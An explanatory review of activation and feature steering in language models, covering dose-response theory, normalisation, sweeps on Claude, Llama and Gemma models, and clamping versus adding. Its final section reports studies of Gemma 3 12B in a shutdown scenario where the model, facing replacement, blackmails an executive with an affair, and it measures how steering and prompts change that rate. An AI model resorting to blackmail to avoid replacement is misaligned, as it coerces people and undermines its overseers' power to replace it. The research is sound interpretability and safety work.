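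As steering strength increases, the probability of a concept other than the target follows one of two patterns. If the concept's tokens all have lower M than the rest of the vocabulary, its probability falls along an S-shaped curve. If none of its tokens has the highest or lowest M, its probability approaches zero at both extremes of steering strength. In the paper's commentary, Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe this second kind of concept as returning to its unsteered value, but the limit in their theorem is zero, and their slides show a bump-shaped curve.

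The remaining theorem covers the cost of steering. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p over the tokens that actually come next in a text, so a higher value means worse prediction. Near α = 0, steering raises it by

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½Vα²,

where V is the variance of M over the unsteered next-token probabilities, averaged over contexts. There is no term in α alone because a perfectly trained model is already at its lowest loss, and a small step in any direction from a minimum costs only a second-order amount. Small steps of equal size up and down therefore cost the same.

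The symmetry is only local. For the three tokens in the example V is 1.56, and the exact increases are as follows.

| Size of coefficient | Cost of amplification | Cost of suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0079 | 0.0077 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2.18 | 1.72 |

Amplification becomes more harmful than suppression in this example because the next term in the expansion grows with α³ and with the skewness of M, which is positive here. In a large vocabulary, a few tokens with very high M would also make amplification more harmful, while a few with very low M would make suppression more harmful.

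*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) analysed steering strength theoretically before Taimeskhanov and colleagues, who describe their own analysis as the first. The earlier paper proves that a steered behaviour score stays above a tanh curve in the coefficient. It also bounds the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question from above by a curve that falls with the square of the coefficient near zero. These results are bounds on real-valued scores under assumptions about the final layer, whereas Taimeskhanov and colleagues obtain exact curves for an artificial model. Both analyses support the conclusion that, at small coefficients, the benefit grows in proportion to the coefficient and the harm grows with its square, so halving a small coefficient gives up half of the benefit and removes three quarters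 of the harm.

### Saturation through normalisation

In the simplified model, cross-entropy grows without limit as α increases. Real transformers behave differently because they normalise each token's residual-stream vector to a standard size before passing it to each layer and again before computing the logits.

The steered vector at the end of a transformer has three parts: the original activation h, the push αv, which the residual stream carries forward, and a remainder R(α) that collects whatever the later layers add in response. Each later layer reads a normalised input, so its output is bounded however large α becomes, and R(α) is bounded too. At large α the push outweighs everything else, and the final normalisation then removes its length. Only its direction is left:

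logits → LN(v)Wᵀ as α → +∞, and logits → LN(−v)Wᵀ as α → −∞,

where LN is the normalisation and W is now the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. Neither limit contains h, so the model gives the same next-token probabilities for every prompt.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose two prompts produce the activations (3, 4) and (−2, 5), and the steering vector is v = (1, 0). Rescaled to length one, the activations are (0.60, 0.80) and (−0.37, 0.93), which are easy to tell apart. After adding αv with α = 100 and rescaling again, they are (1.00, 0.04) and (1.00, 0.05), which are almost identical.

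Cross-entropy should therefore level off at large |α|. A flat stretch at the end of a cross-entropy curve means that the model has already stopped responding to its input, not that further steering has become harmless.

The paper's proof uses a common form of normalisation for which LN(−v) = −LN(v), so the logits under extreme amplification are the exact negatives of those under extreme suppression. The most likely token in one limit is therefore the least likely in the other. The two plateaus can still differ in height, because negating the logits can change how badly they predict ordinary text.

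Normalisation also means that an activation's angle matters, not just its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* reports that seven language models represent concepts mainly in the angles of their activations, though length still affects how stable steering is. Adding a steering vector changes both angle and length, and the simplified model can't separate the two because it has no normalisation.

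### The tests

Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked for these shapes in eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. The others were three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, two more of Qwen 3, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The twelve concepts included traits such as joy, evil, lying and sycophancy, and topics such as maths and medicine. Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 passages displaying each concept. The comparison passages either expressed the opposite concept or were generated by the model under study from an empty prompt. In the main experiments, the researchers used the empty-prompt passages and steered a middle layer at every token of the prompt.

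To test the theorem on tokens, the researchers took the eight most likely next tokens at α = 200 and plotted their probabilities back to α = 0. As α increased, most of the probabilities rose and then fell, while a few rose throughout. The tokens generally suited the concept at middle and late layers ("ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, "murderous" and "terror" for evil), but fewer did at early layers. The pattern also appeared when the researchers steered only the last token, used contrasting comparison passages or built the vectors from just 10 passages of each kind.

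This way of choosing tokens favours those the theory predicts will dominate, because it leaves out any token that has faded completely by α = 200. It provides little evidence about the order in which the rest of the vocabulary peaks. The theory is also less successful at predicting which tokens will dominate. These should be the tokens with the most extreme M, but the researchers generally found this only when they steered the final layer, which has no layers after it.

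For concepts, they sampled 384 completions at each coefficient, 32 for each of 12 prompts, and asked Gemma 3 12B whether each one expressed the concept. The share of positive answers mostly followed an S-shaped curve over coefficients from −40 to 40. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a tanh trend of this kind, so the theorem explains a known pattern as well as predicting new cases.

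To measure how much steering harmed general performance, the researchers computed cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. In every model, cross-entropy formed a U shape around zero and levelled off at large coefficients on both sides. The U shape was the prediction that held most consistently. The theory assumes that the unsteered model is at a minimum of loss, but several of the models had received further training as chat assistants, so they weren't at a minimum on web text. Their curves could therefore have a slight tilt at zero, too small to see on plots that run from −100 to 100. The researchers also steered towards "evil" and tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Scores fell as α increased.

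### Departures from the sigmoid

The theory matches the concept curves least well. The paper's appendix describes the prediction as partially verified, "more often true than false". Curves for lying were less clean than curves for joy, early layers gave erratic results, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models. At some coefficients the most likely next token was a hyphen or a full stop, and the output broke down into punctuation instead of moving towards the concept. The researchers compared shapes on plots and reported no goodness-of-fit statistics, so they did not test whether a sigmoid fits better than other curves.

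One failure came from the scoring. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured presence of the concept rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from loosely related words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judging model had counted as evil. Giving the judge a stricter prompt, with examples of what should not count, removed most of that rise. The researchers wrote this prompt after seeing the dip, so the result is stronger evidence for their diagnosis than for the sigmoid. The scores of three instruction-tuned judges from different families all showed the S shape, but a small base model was unreliable as a judge.

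The original judging prompt also affects the upper end of the curves. It accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a steered model that repeats "joyful" for every prompt would score 1. The theory predicts this output at large α, so the flat top of a measured curve can come from broken text. If the scoring required coherent text, the curve would rise and then fall, as in the earlier example of a therapeutic window.

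Other scores do fall as steering gets stronger. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) audited steering across several model families and found that, after controlling for unspecific changes, the effect rose, peaked at low to intermediate strengths and then declined. It attributes the decline to damage to the output distribution. The effect described by the theorem on tokens may also contribute, because a score that depends on a few particular words can fall while the concept as a whole gains, as token B's probability does in the example. The coefficients in the eleven-model plots mostly multiply vectors of unequal length, so the shapes of the curves can be compared across models, but the positions of their peaks and midpoints cannot.

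Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, found a departure that exposes the limits of the simplified model more directly. They compared the probabilities of matched answers, one expressing a concept and one expressing its opposite. The log-odds between the answers rose in a straight line at small coefficients, bent, and flattened out at large ones. Exponential reweighting gives two tokens log-odds of

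ln(p(A)/p(B)) + α(M(A) − M(B)),

which is a straight line however large α becomes. The flattening therefore needs something that the simplified model lacks. Normalisation would produce it, because the logits themselves converge. Xu and colleagues instead attribute the bend, and the loss of general competence on both sides of zero, to activations leaving the region that they occupy on ordinary text. Their curves alone don't decide between these explanations, since both predict levelling off in both directions.

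### What the theory implies for suppression and amplification

The same formula applies on both sides of α = 0. Each token's probability is a smooth function of α, and the factor exp(αM(z)) raises some tokens and lowers others according to the sign of αM(z). A single mechanism would therefore produce an S-shaped sweep that passes smoothly through zero.

The theory is less useful for understanding the edges of the natural range, because its simplified model has no natural range. The same matrix W decodes every vector, however far it lies from any that the model learned, so moving far from the learned vectors has no special effect. The assumptions therefore rule out a second regime at the edges, and its absence is not a finding.

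Although the mechanism is shared, the destinations differ. For tokens in the target concept,

M(z) = ln(a(z)/b(z)),

whatever the comparison contexts are. For every other token,

M(z) = −s · ln(a(z)/b(z)),

where s is the share of comparison contexts that belong to that token's own concept. The target concept thus fixes where amplification ends, while the choice of comparison text fixes where suppression ends.

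Suppose ln(a/b) is 2 for every token. If all the comparison contexts express the opposite concept, that concept's tokens have M = −2, and α = −1 multiplies their weight by 7.4 before rescaling. If the opposite concept makes up only a tenth of a random comparison set, its tokens have M = −0.2, and their weight is multiplied by 1.2. In both cases the weight of the target's tokens falls by a factor of 7.4. Two vectors can therefore suppress a trait equally but produce quite different text in its place.

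The token experiments with negative coefficients are consistent with this. Steering with coefficients down to −200 produced the same rise-and-fall pattern, but none of the most likely tokens at −200 were related to the steered concept. Strongly reducing joy shifted the models to a separate set of words, which need not express sadness or neutrality. A concept score would miss this change because it can only indicate that joy is absent.

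### Choosing a coefficient

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose first finding α*, the largest coefficient before the model clearly degenerates, either because a few tokens take nearly all the probability or because the output no longer depends on the prompt. They then propose searching between 0 and α* for the coefficient that produces the concept most strongly within a set limit on quality loss, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy. The theory doesn't supply a value for α*, so the search still has to run on the actual model. Peaks also occur at different coefficients in different contexts, so a value calibrated on one set of prompts may be wrong for another.

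The paper states the rule for positive coefficients only. A researcher who wants to suppress a trait would need a separate limit for negative coefficients, since positive and negative steering reduce quality equally only for small steps. The concept score is also a poor guide to suppression once it has reached zero, so the researcher would have to rely mostly on the quality budget.

### What the simplified model leaves out

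The derivation applies to difference-of-means vectors, and the researchers leave sparse autoencoders to future work. A ReLU feature's activation cannot go below zero, but the vectors in the simplified model have no such limit. The derivation also does not cover clamping, because clamping has no single coefficient.

In the simplified model, only W follows the steered vector, so no later layers can compensate for a component that an experimenter has removed. In a real transformer, the remainder R(α) includes this compensation. Because R(α) is bounded while αv is not, later layers can offset only a limited amount of steering. Their influence should be greatest at small and moderate coefficients, where the theory would otherwise predict near-symmetry.

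Real concepts also overlap. A word such as "cold" can describe weather, sadness or cruelty, and a prompt can involve several concepts at once. Von Rütte and colleagues could not steer models towards appropriateness (complying with harmless requests and refusing toxic ones) with any method they tried, because the models did not separate it from compliance in general. The theorem that steering always raises the target concept assumes that the steering vector isolates that concept. A vector that mixes two concepts can raise the wrong one at every positive coefficient.

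## Turning 29 features up and down in Claude 3 Sonnet

Taimeskhanov and colleagues left sparse-autoencoder features to future work, but Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic had already turned such features both up and down in October 2024. They chose 29 features from the largest Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder. Most concerned social bias or politics, such as "gender bias awareness", and a few concerned topics such as Asian food. They steered the model with one feature at a time, at nine steering factors from −20 to 20, and applied the steering to the question as well as the answer.

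The researchers measured ability with MMLU and with PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. For bias they used BBQ, a benchmark that covers nine kinds of social bias, and multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration that a language model had written. They sampled ten answers to each question and treated the share of samples that gave each answer as the model's probability of giving it.

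### Ability between −5 and 5

MMLU accuracy was highest between factors −5 and 5 for all 29 features and dropped sharply outside that range. PubMedQA gave a similar range, which Durmus and colleagues (2024), in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, describe as "mostly shared" across features. The researchers call the range a "sweet spot". It corresponds to the usable window, provided that doses inside it also change the target behaviour, because a feature that did nothing at these doses would also leave MMLU accuracy flat. In the bias tests, several features shifted the model's answers within this range, by up to 50 percentage points.

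The tested factors are too far apart to show whether suppression and amplification are equally safe, even though the limits are −5 and 5. If the nine factors are symmetric around zero, there are four on each side, including ±5 and ±20. At most three per side then lie outside the window, one fewer than Pinto's minimum for fitting a curve. Suppose the next factors out were −10 and 10, and accuracy began to fall at −6 on one side and 9 on the other. Accuracy would be normal at ±5 and reduced at ±10, so the sweep would still give limits of −5 and 5. The post describes the decline in words, for both sides together, and gives no separate figures for each side. The appendix's sample outputs use only factors 0, 5 and 12, so none of them show suppression.

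Accuracy may fall gradually, with no sharp edges to the window. In the theory of steering strength, the model's prediction loss rises in proportion to the square of the coefficient when the coefficient is small. If accuracy behaved the same way and fell by 30 points at factor 20, it would fall by 7.5 points at 10 and 1.9 at 5. In noisy data, this smooth curve would look like a flat stretch followed by a steep drop.

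The noise comes partly from sampling. Ten samples per question give a standard error of up to 16 percentage points on one question, or 1.6 points averaged over 100 questions. The researchers attribute the fluctuations in their plots, especially around factor 0, to this. An error at factor 0 affects the comparison between amplification and suppression more than an error elsewhere, because both effects are measured from that baseline. If the measured baseline for a trait is 2 points too high, the rise under amplification looks 2 points too small and the fall under suppression looks 2 points too large.

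The researchers were surprised that all 29 features had the same sweet spot. The coarse grid explains part of this, because any feature whose limit lay between 5 and the next dose would show the same range. The damage may also depend mostly on the length of the added vector and very little on which feature is steered. Steering along random directions with vectors of equal length would test this, but the post reports no such control.

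The sweep does establish that large doses reduce ability in both directions, and that factors up to 5 in either direction do little damage to multiple-choice performance. If a factor counts multiples of the feature's maximum activation, as in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the natural range runs only from 0 to 1, so MMLU accuracy held up at factors well outside that range and declined at factors several times larger.

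It is unclear whether factor 0 means the unmodified model or one with the feature switched off. The benchmark *AxBench* lists this sweep among studies that clamp, but the post's discussion of limitations calls the method additive, and the appendix labels factor 0 "baseline".

Experiments on smaller models have found less room for safe steering. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), clamping features to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests also made it refuse harmless ones and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a benchmark question, so excessive refusal doesn't obviously explain the lower scores. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested an automatic feature-steering tool from the company Goodfire on two Llama models, with 14 steering requests and 171 MMLU questions. The tool changed the target behaviours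 but substantially reduced the models' performance.

### Effects on bias and political answers

Inside the window, the researchers reported these changes, among others:

| Feature | Outcome | Change | Factors compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | up 10% | −5 and 5 |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | up 13% | −5 and 5 |
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | Anti-abortion answers | up 50% | −5 and 5 |
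| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | down 47% | −5 and 5 |
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | Anti-immigration answers | up 21.6% | −5 and 5 |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | 3.9% change | −5 and 5 |
| Multiple perspectives | Age bias score | down 17% | 0 and 5 |
| Multiple perspectives | Disability bias score | down 7% | 0 and 5 |

For the political answers, the changes are in percentage points.

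Most of these numbers compare the two ends of the window, which hides any difference between suppression and amplification. A 50-point rise in anti-abortion answers could run from 25% through an unsteered 50% to 75%, with both sides contributing equally, or from 45% through 50% to 95%, with nearly all of the change coming from amplification. The numbers for the "multiple perspectives" feature start from 0, so they measure only amplification. The post's text never compares −5 with 0, so none of its numbers measures suppression alone. The plots include the intermediate factors, and publishing the rates behind them would show how much each side contributes for these features.

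Floors and chance levels also complicate the comparison. The left-wing feature lowered anti-immigration answers from 25% to almost zero, leaving little room for any further reduction. The political neutrality feature raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. The researchers take this as a sign of neutrality, but a model answering two-option questions at random would also score 50%. The stable MMLU accuracy makes general breakdown an unlikely explanation, though steering could impair a model's answers to one kind of question without lowering its MMLU accuracy.

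A feature's label was a poor guide to its effects. The pro-life feature changed answers about immigration more than five times as much as the feature for immigrants taking jobs. Researchers label features by the text that activates them, but turning a feature up doesn't necessarily make the model express more of the attitude that text seems to convey. Turning up the gender bias awareness feature, for example, raised measured gender bias. The researchers suggest that the model may have overemphasised gender in its answers, which the benchmark counted as bias. At factor 5, the model completed a sentence about a nurse with "she" and added a paragraph on the history of nursing. At factor 12, it answered the same request with remarks about men in elementary teaching.

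Results were more encouraging for two features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives". Amplifying either one tended to lower bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. However, the neutrality feature also slightly reduced BBQ accuracy at doses that seemed safe based on MMLU results. A dose range that looks safe on one ability test can therefore be too wide for another.

Ordinary prompts had comparable effects. Durmus and colleagues found that the model gave anti-abortion answers 12.8% of the time when a prompt described general support for abortion rights, and 83.0% when it described general opposition. A prompt describing strong opposition produced only 68.05%, so stronger wording did not always have a stronger effect either. The abortion prompts also changed answers about immigration. Anti-immigration answers rose from 16.3% with the general-support prompt to 51.45% with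 the general-opposition prompt. Side effects on related topics are therefore not unique to feature steering, and may reflect how the model associates political views.

### "Ungrammatical" internal states

The researchers warn that adding a feature may produce internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" from the model's perspective. They propose three alternatives, which they think might help especially when the aim is to reduce a feature's influence:

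- Multiplicative steering rescales features that are already active. With a multiplier of 0.5, an activation of 6 becomes 3 and an activation of 0 stays at 0.
- Projective steering zeroes out the feature's direction, which also affects correlated features.
- Conditional steering changes one feature only when another is active. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* includes a method of this kind, which sets a refusal feature when the model processes a topic it is supposed to have unlearned.

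The MMLU results show why the warning matters for suppression. A gender bias feature is presumably inactive on nearly every token of a chemistry question, so any accuracy lost there at −20 must come from pushing the feature below zero, not from removing it. Multiplicative steering would not change the model's activations on those tokens. The sweep therefore provides little evidence about how much accuracy the model would lose if a feature were removed.

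### The Eiffel Tower Llama

*The Eiffel Tower Llama* reports the most detailed later sweep of amplifying a single feature. The project tried to recreate Anthropic's 2024 demonstration of a Claude model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, and a feature at layer 15 that responds to the Eiffel Tower. The feature's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data was 4.77.

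The right coefficient depended on the prompt. At 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive nonsense. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. Neither coefficient worked well for both prompts, and an average curve would hide this difference between them.

For the full sweep, the researchers used 50 prompts and asked another language model to grade each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it mentioned the tower, followed the instruction and read fluently. Mentions of the tower rose with the coefficient, then fell as the text turned into strings such as "E E E E". The best strength was about half the length of a typical activation vector at that layer, or roughly twice the feature's natural maximum. Only strengths close to that value worked well.

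Each answer's combined score was the harmonic mean of its three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero and at least 1 otherwise. On 400 further prompts at the best dose, the average grades were 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, but the average combined score was only 0.44, so at least 56% of answers scored zero on at least one of the three measures. Instructing the unsteered model to mention the tower gave a combined score of 1.67.

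OpenAI researchers independently arrived at a similar dose. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training, they measured steering strength in units of the typical activation size at a layer. They found that 0.4 was a good compromise between effect and coherence for most features. They then tested each of the 40 most promising features at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the highest strength at which no more than 10% of outputs were incoherent. They ran a separate search from −0.05 to −0.75 for suppression. This gave each feature its own positive and negative limits, on a much finer grid than the Claude sweep. However, the negative search used models that were already misaligned, so the two sets of limits can't be combined into a single dose-response curve.

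Multiples of the maximum activation transfer less well between models. Anthropic's demonstrations often used 5 to 10 times a feature's maximum, which for the Eiffel Tower feature would mean coefficients of about 24 to 48, but Llama almost always produced nonsense at coefficients above 20.

The upper limit also depends on how the model generates text. When the researchers lowered the sampling temperature and penalised repeated words, the steered answers became more fluent and still mentioned the Eiffel Tower. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features together worked only marginally better than steering one. This is weak evidence against Templeton and colleagues' suggestion that a single feature needs extreme values because the features that usually activate with it are missing. The eight features may have been near-duplicates, or the search may have missed the best combination.

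### Clamping and adding compared

The Eiffel Tower researchers also compared clamping with adding, using the coefficient that had worked best for adding. Clamping produced more mentions of the tower and did no more harm to fluency. This result is more convincing because the coefficient favored adding.

Adding to a feature's activation can overshoot when steering succeeds, because once the answer mentions the tower, the feature becomes active by itself and the added amount comes on top. Clamping prevents this, but it improved mentions of the tower and not fluency, so avoiding overshoot may not explain the improvement. The researchers suggest that clamping counteracts other features that suppress the tower. That would be surprising if they read the activation from the autoencoder. Activations there are never negative, so clamping to 8 would never push harder than adding 8.

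*AxBench* found the opposite in Google's Gemma 2 models. On the same three-part score from 0 to 2, adding averaged 0.165 and clamping averaged 0.088. The gap was large in the 2-billion-parameter model (0.164 against 0.062) and smaller in the 9-billion-parameter model (0.166 against 0.123). Clamping only where the activation was below the target made no significant difference. Surprisingly, small clamp values, like large ones, increased mentions of the concept and made the model follow instructions less well.

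The benchmark's formula for clamping may explain this. As printed, it subtracts the encoder's raw output, without first setting inactive features to zero. If the code does the same, a token with a raw value of −8 moves by 10 when the target is 2 and by 12 when the target is 4. Doubling the target would then increase the dose by only a fifth, and even the weakest setting would be a strong dose.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, re-examined the benchmark's low scores for sparse autoencoders. They labelled features in Gemma 2 9B by matching their activations to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. They then clamped each feature at 20 strengths from 100 to 575 and chose the best strength for each. On several topics, steering came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but remained below prompting. Randomly chosen features with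 their published labels still scored about as badly as in the original benchmark. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from better features and labels, and the result doesn't show that clamping beats adding. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

They could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a public set of autoencoders called Llama Scope, although the Eiffel Tower project had some success on the same model with different ones. The choice of autoencoder therefore seems to affect how well steering works. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives examples from Gemma 2 2B in which features from autoencoders trained to use the order of the text worked over a wider range of strengths than features from a standard alternative, which needed precise tuning and otherwise made the model repeat tokens. These are selected case studies, so they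 show that the usable range can vary between autoencoders, but not by how much.

A fair comparison of clamping and adding also needs a definition of equal dose. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. They transferred feature activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects to see whether a model's preference for "is" or "are" would change accordingly. Two methods of computing the activations produced pushes of different sizes, so they rescaled one to match the other.

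On 304 new inputs to Llama, the reference method reversed the model's preference 175 times. With the total length of the pushes matched, the other method failed to reverse 11 of those preferences and reversed one that the reference method had not. With the pushes matched instead by how far each moved the model's next-token probabilities, the two methods agreed on every input. In a smaller test on gendered pronouns, matching the length separately at each token gave the closest agreement. What is held equal can therefore change which intervention looks stronger, and neither the Eiffel Tower comparison nor *AxBench* controlled for this.

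### Crowded features and smaller doses

Sweeping every feature takes a lot of compute, so Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict the required dose from the autoencoder alone. They defined a feature's threshold dose as the smallest coefficient that raised the model's refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They tested eight positive coefficients from 0.25 to 20 on features related to refusal. They compared the thresholds with each feature's crowding, measured as the average cosine similarity between its direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours.

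More crowded features tended to cross the threshold at smaller coefficients in Gemma 2 9B (rank correlation −0.55) and, more weakly, in Llama 3.1 8B (about −0.2). In Qwen3 8B, crowding did not predict the order of the features that reached the threshold.

The proposed explanation is that steering one feature also moves its neighbours. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 5 units along one also adds 2 units along the other. When the neighbours promote the same behaviour, their effects add up. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with refusal as the neighbours of hard ones. Crowding should therefore help steering only when the nearby features relate to the target behaviour.

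The prediction ranks features but does not give the dose each one needs. In one Gemma 2 2B experiment, 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold did so at a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5, so the grid of coefficients could barely distinguish them. In a late layer of the 9B model, 46% of features never reached the threshold.

Khan and colleagues left suppression to later work, but they noted that refusals fell substantially in this late layer at a coefficient of −20. The drop could mean that the features respond more readily to suppression, but it could also come from degenerate text. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so degenerate text counts as compliance, which would make suppression look more effective and amplification less effective. They filtered out degenerate answers from their main measurements, but the check at −20 used raw outputs.

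Crowding may also increase side effects, so a feature with a low threshold dose may still have a narrow therapeutic window. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models and counted how many features in a later layer changed. In GPT-2 small, steering more crowded features changed more of the later features, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia 70M and Llama 3.1 8B, the best predictor of this count was how strongly the steered feature's direction directly affects the output logits. Duan used a single coefficient of 1 for the main comparison, so the results don't show whether side effects in crowded features grow faster with dose than the intended effect does.

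## A calm-to-desperate direction in Gemma 3 12B and other two-sided sweeps

The Claude 3 Sonnet sweep covered both signs but reported them together, and the Eiffel Tower project tested only amplification. Several studies from 2026 report results for each sign separately. One, posted on LessWrong, steered Google's Gemma 3 12B between calm and desperation in a fictional scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. The study tested only five coefficients, but it scored coherence separately at each one, so readers can tell a change in behaviour from a breakdown.

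### The shutdown scenario

In Anthropic's scenario, the model plays an AI assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. The model can use the affair as leverage or send only honest messages.

An earlier project, *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, ran this scenario 100 times per condition. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed in 28% of runs, although its written reasoning mentioned using leverage in 95%. Adding three lines of instructions that permitted any strategy raised the rate to 61%, while safety instructions lowered it to 15%. The prompt therefore determines how far steering can raise or lower the rate. When the scenario included only the threat of replacement, or only a conflict between the model's goals and the company's, the rate was 1% or 0%, so suppression could barely lower it.

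### Blackmail and coherence at five coefficients

For the steering study, the researcher built a direction from 20 pairs of sentences and added it at layer 16 of 48. Each pair described the same situation, once in desperate terms and once in calm terms. Positive coefficients push towards desperation and negative ones towards calm. Each condition had 15 to 20 runs. The table assumes 15 because all the published rates match whole numbers of runs out of 15. The 95% intervals use Wilson's formula, which suits small samples.

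| Coefficient | Blackmail | 95% interval | Coherent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (calm) | 0 of 15 (0.00) | 0–20% | 11 of 15 (0.73) | 48–89% |
| −1 | 2 of 15 (0.13) | 4–38% | 15 of 15 (1.00) | 80–100% |
| 0 | 10 of 15 (0.67) | 42–85% | 15 of 15 (1.00) | 80–100% |
| +1 | 12 of 15 (0.80) | 55–93% | 12 of 15 (0.80) | 55–93% |
| +2 (desperate) | 0 of 15 (0.00) | 0–20% | 1 of 15 (0.07) | 1–30% |

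The fall from 10 blackmail runs to 2 at −1 is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.008 on Fisher's exact test), and coherence did not drop. The rise from 10 to 12 at +1 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.7).

The blackmail rate is zero at both ends of the sweep, but only the zero at −2 is good evidence that steering reduces blackmail. In the unsteered model, a third of the outputs that make sense contain no blackmail. At −2, 11 outputs made sense and none contained blackmail. The chance of that would be about 1 in 177,000 if the calm push had no effect on blackmail. At +2, only one output made sense, so the zero there is no evidence that extreme desperation prevents blackmail. A graph of the blackmail rate alone would show a hump that could be mistaken for hormesis.

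Breakdown also affects the blackmail rate at +1, where three outputs were incoherent. If incoherent text can't contain blackmail, all 12 coherent outputs contained it. Moving from 0 to −1 cut the odds of blackmail by a factor of 13, from 10:5 to 2:13. Raising the unsteered odds by the same factor would give a rate of 96%, or between 11 and 12 of 12 coherent outputs. The data are therefore compatible with a single logistic curve for blackmail on both sides of zero steering. Coherence was clearly asymmetric, though, with 11 of 15 outputs coherent at −2 and 1 of 15 at +2 (p ≈ 0.0005).

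Five doses are too few to test this with fitted curves. Each side has only three points, including the shared zero, for a curve with four parameters. For example, if the blackmail rate on the calm side eventually falls to zero, a curve with a steepness of 1 and a midpoint of 0.25 passes through the rates at 0 and −1, but so does one with a steepness of 4 and a midpoint of 0.71. These curves predict rates of 7% and 1% respectively at −2. Both predictions fit a count of 0 in 15, so the midpoint is uncertain by a factor of almost three. The desperate side has even less information because the text at +2 is unusable. More doses between −1 and +1 would help most.

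### Random directions as a control

To check that a steering effect doesn't come only from the size of the added vector, researchers usually also test random vectors of the same length. In GPT-2-XL, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) found that a random vector matched in length to its "Anger − Calm" vector made little visible difference at coefficient 1 but noticeably changed the output at coefficient 10.

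The Gemma study ran four random directions at magnitude 2, and all gave 0% blackmail and 0% coherence. The blackmail figure is uninformative because nonsense can't contain a threat. Desperation at +2 damaged coherence about as much as a random push of the same length, so the calm push is the unusual one. One possible reason is that the shutdown prompt already puts activations near the desperate end of their natural range, so a calm push moves them back through ordinary values while a desperate push moves them out of the range. Repeating the sweep on a relaxed prompt would test this. If the explanation is right, the calm push should then make the text incoherent at a smaller magnitude.

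All four random directions the researcher tested destroyed coherence, but with so small a sample, the 95% interval for the share of random directions that do so starts at 51%. They also ran no random directions at magnitude 1, so the cleanest result, 13% blackmail with full coherence, has no matched control.

Equal length also doesn't guarantee an equal dose. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match vectors by how much they change the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts. They measure the change as a KL divergence, which for small pushes is roughly

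KL ≈ ½c² · vᵀFv,

where c is the coefficient, v is the direction, and the matrix F (the Fisher information) measures how sensitive the probabilities are to movement in each direction. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of vᵀFv, so Gemma's random vectors may have been stronger doses than its calm vector. However, v and −v always have the same value. Sensitivity to small pushes therefore can't explain why calm and desperation differ from each other at ±2.

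Luo and colleagues compared a vector that reduces sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) with 320 random directions in Qwen3-14B, holding the KL divergence equal. The vector shifted the logit difference between answers by 4.23, and the random directions shifted it by an average of 1.12, or 26.5% as much, although they were almost perpendicular to the vector. A researcher who compared the vector only with the unsteered model would attribute the full shift of 4.23 to the concept.

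Some researchers use a stricter control, rebuilding the steering vector from the same example pairs after randomly swapping the positive and negative labels. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of such vectors still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original. The four that outperformed the original all had similarities above 0.8, so they were nearly the same vector.

### A decision direction that did not steer

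The Gemma study also looked for a direction that separates runs about to end in blackmail from runs about to refrain from it. By the end of the model's reasoning, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could distinguish the two with an AUROC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In an early test, blackmail fell when the model was steered against this direction, but it fell just as much with a random push of the same size. In a later test at three layers, the rate fell from 67% to between 53% and 60%, which was within the noise.

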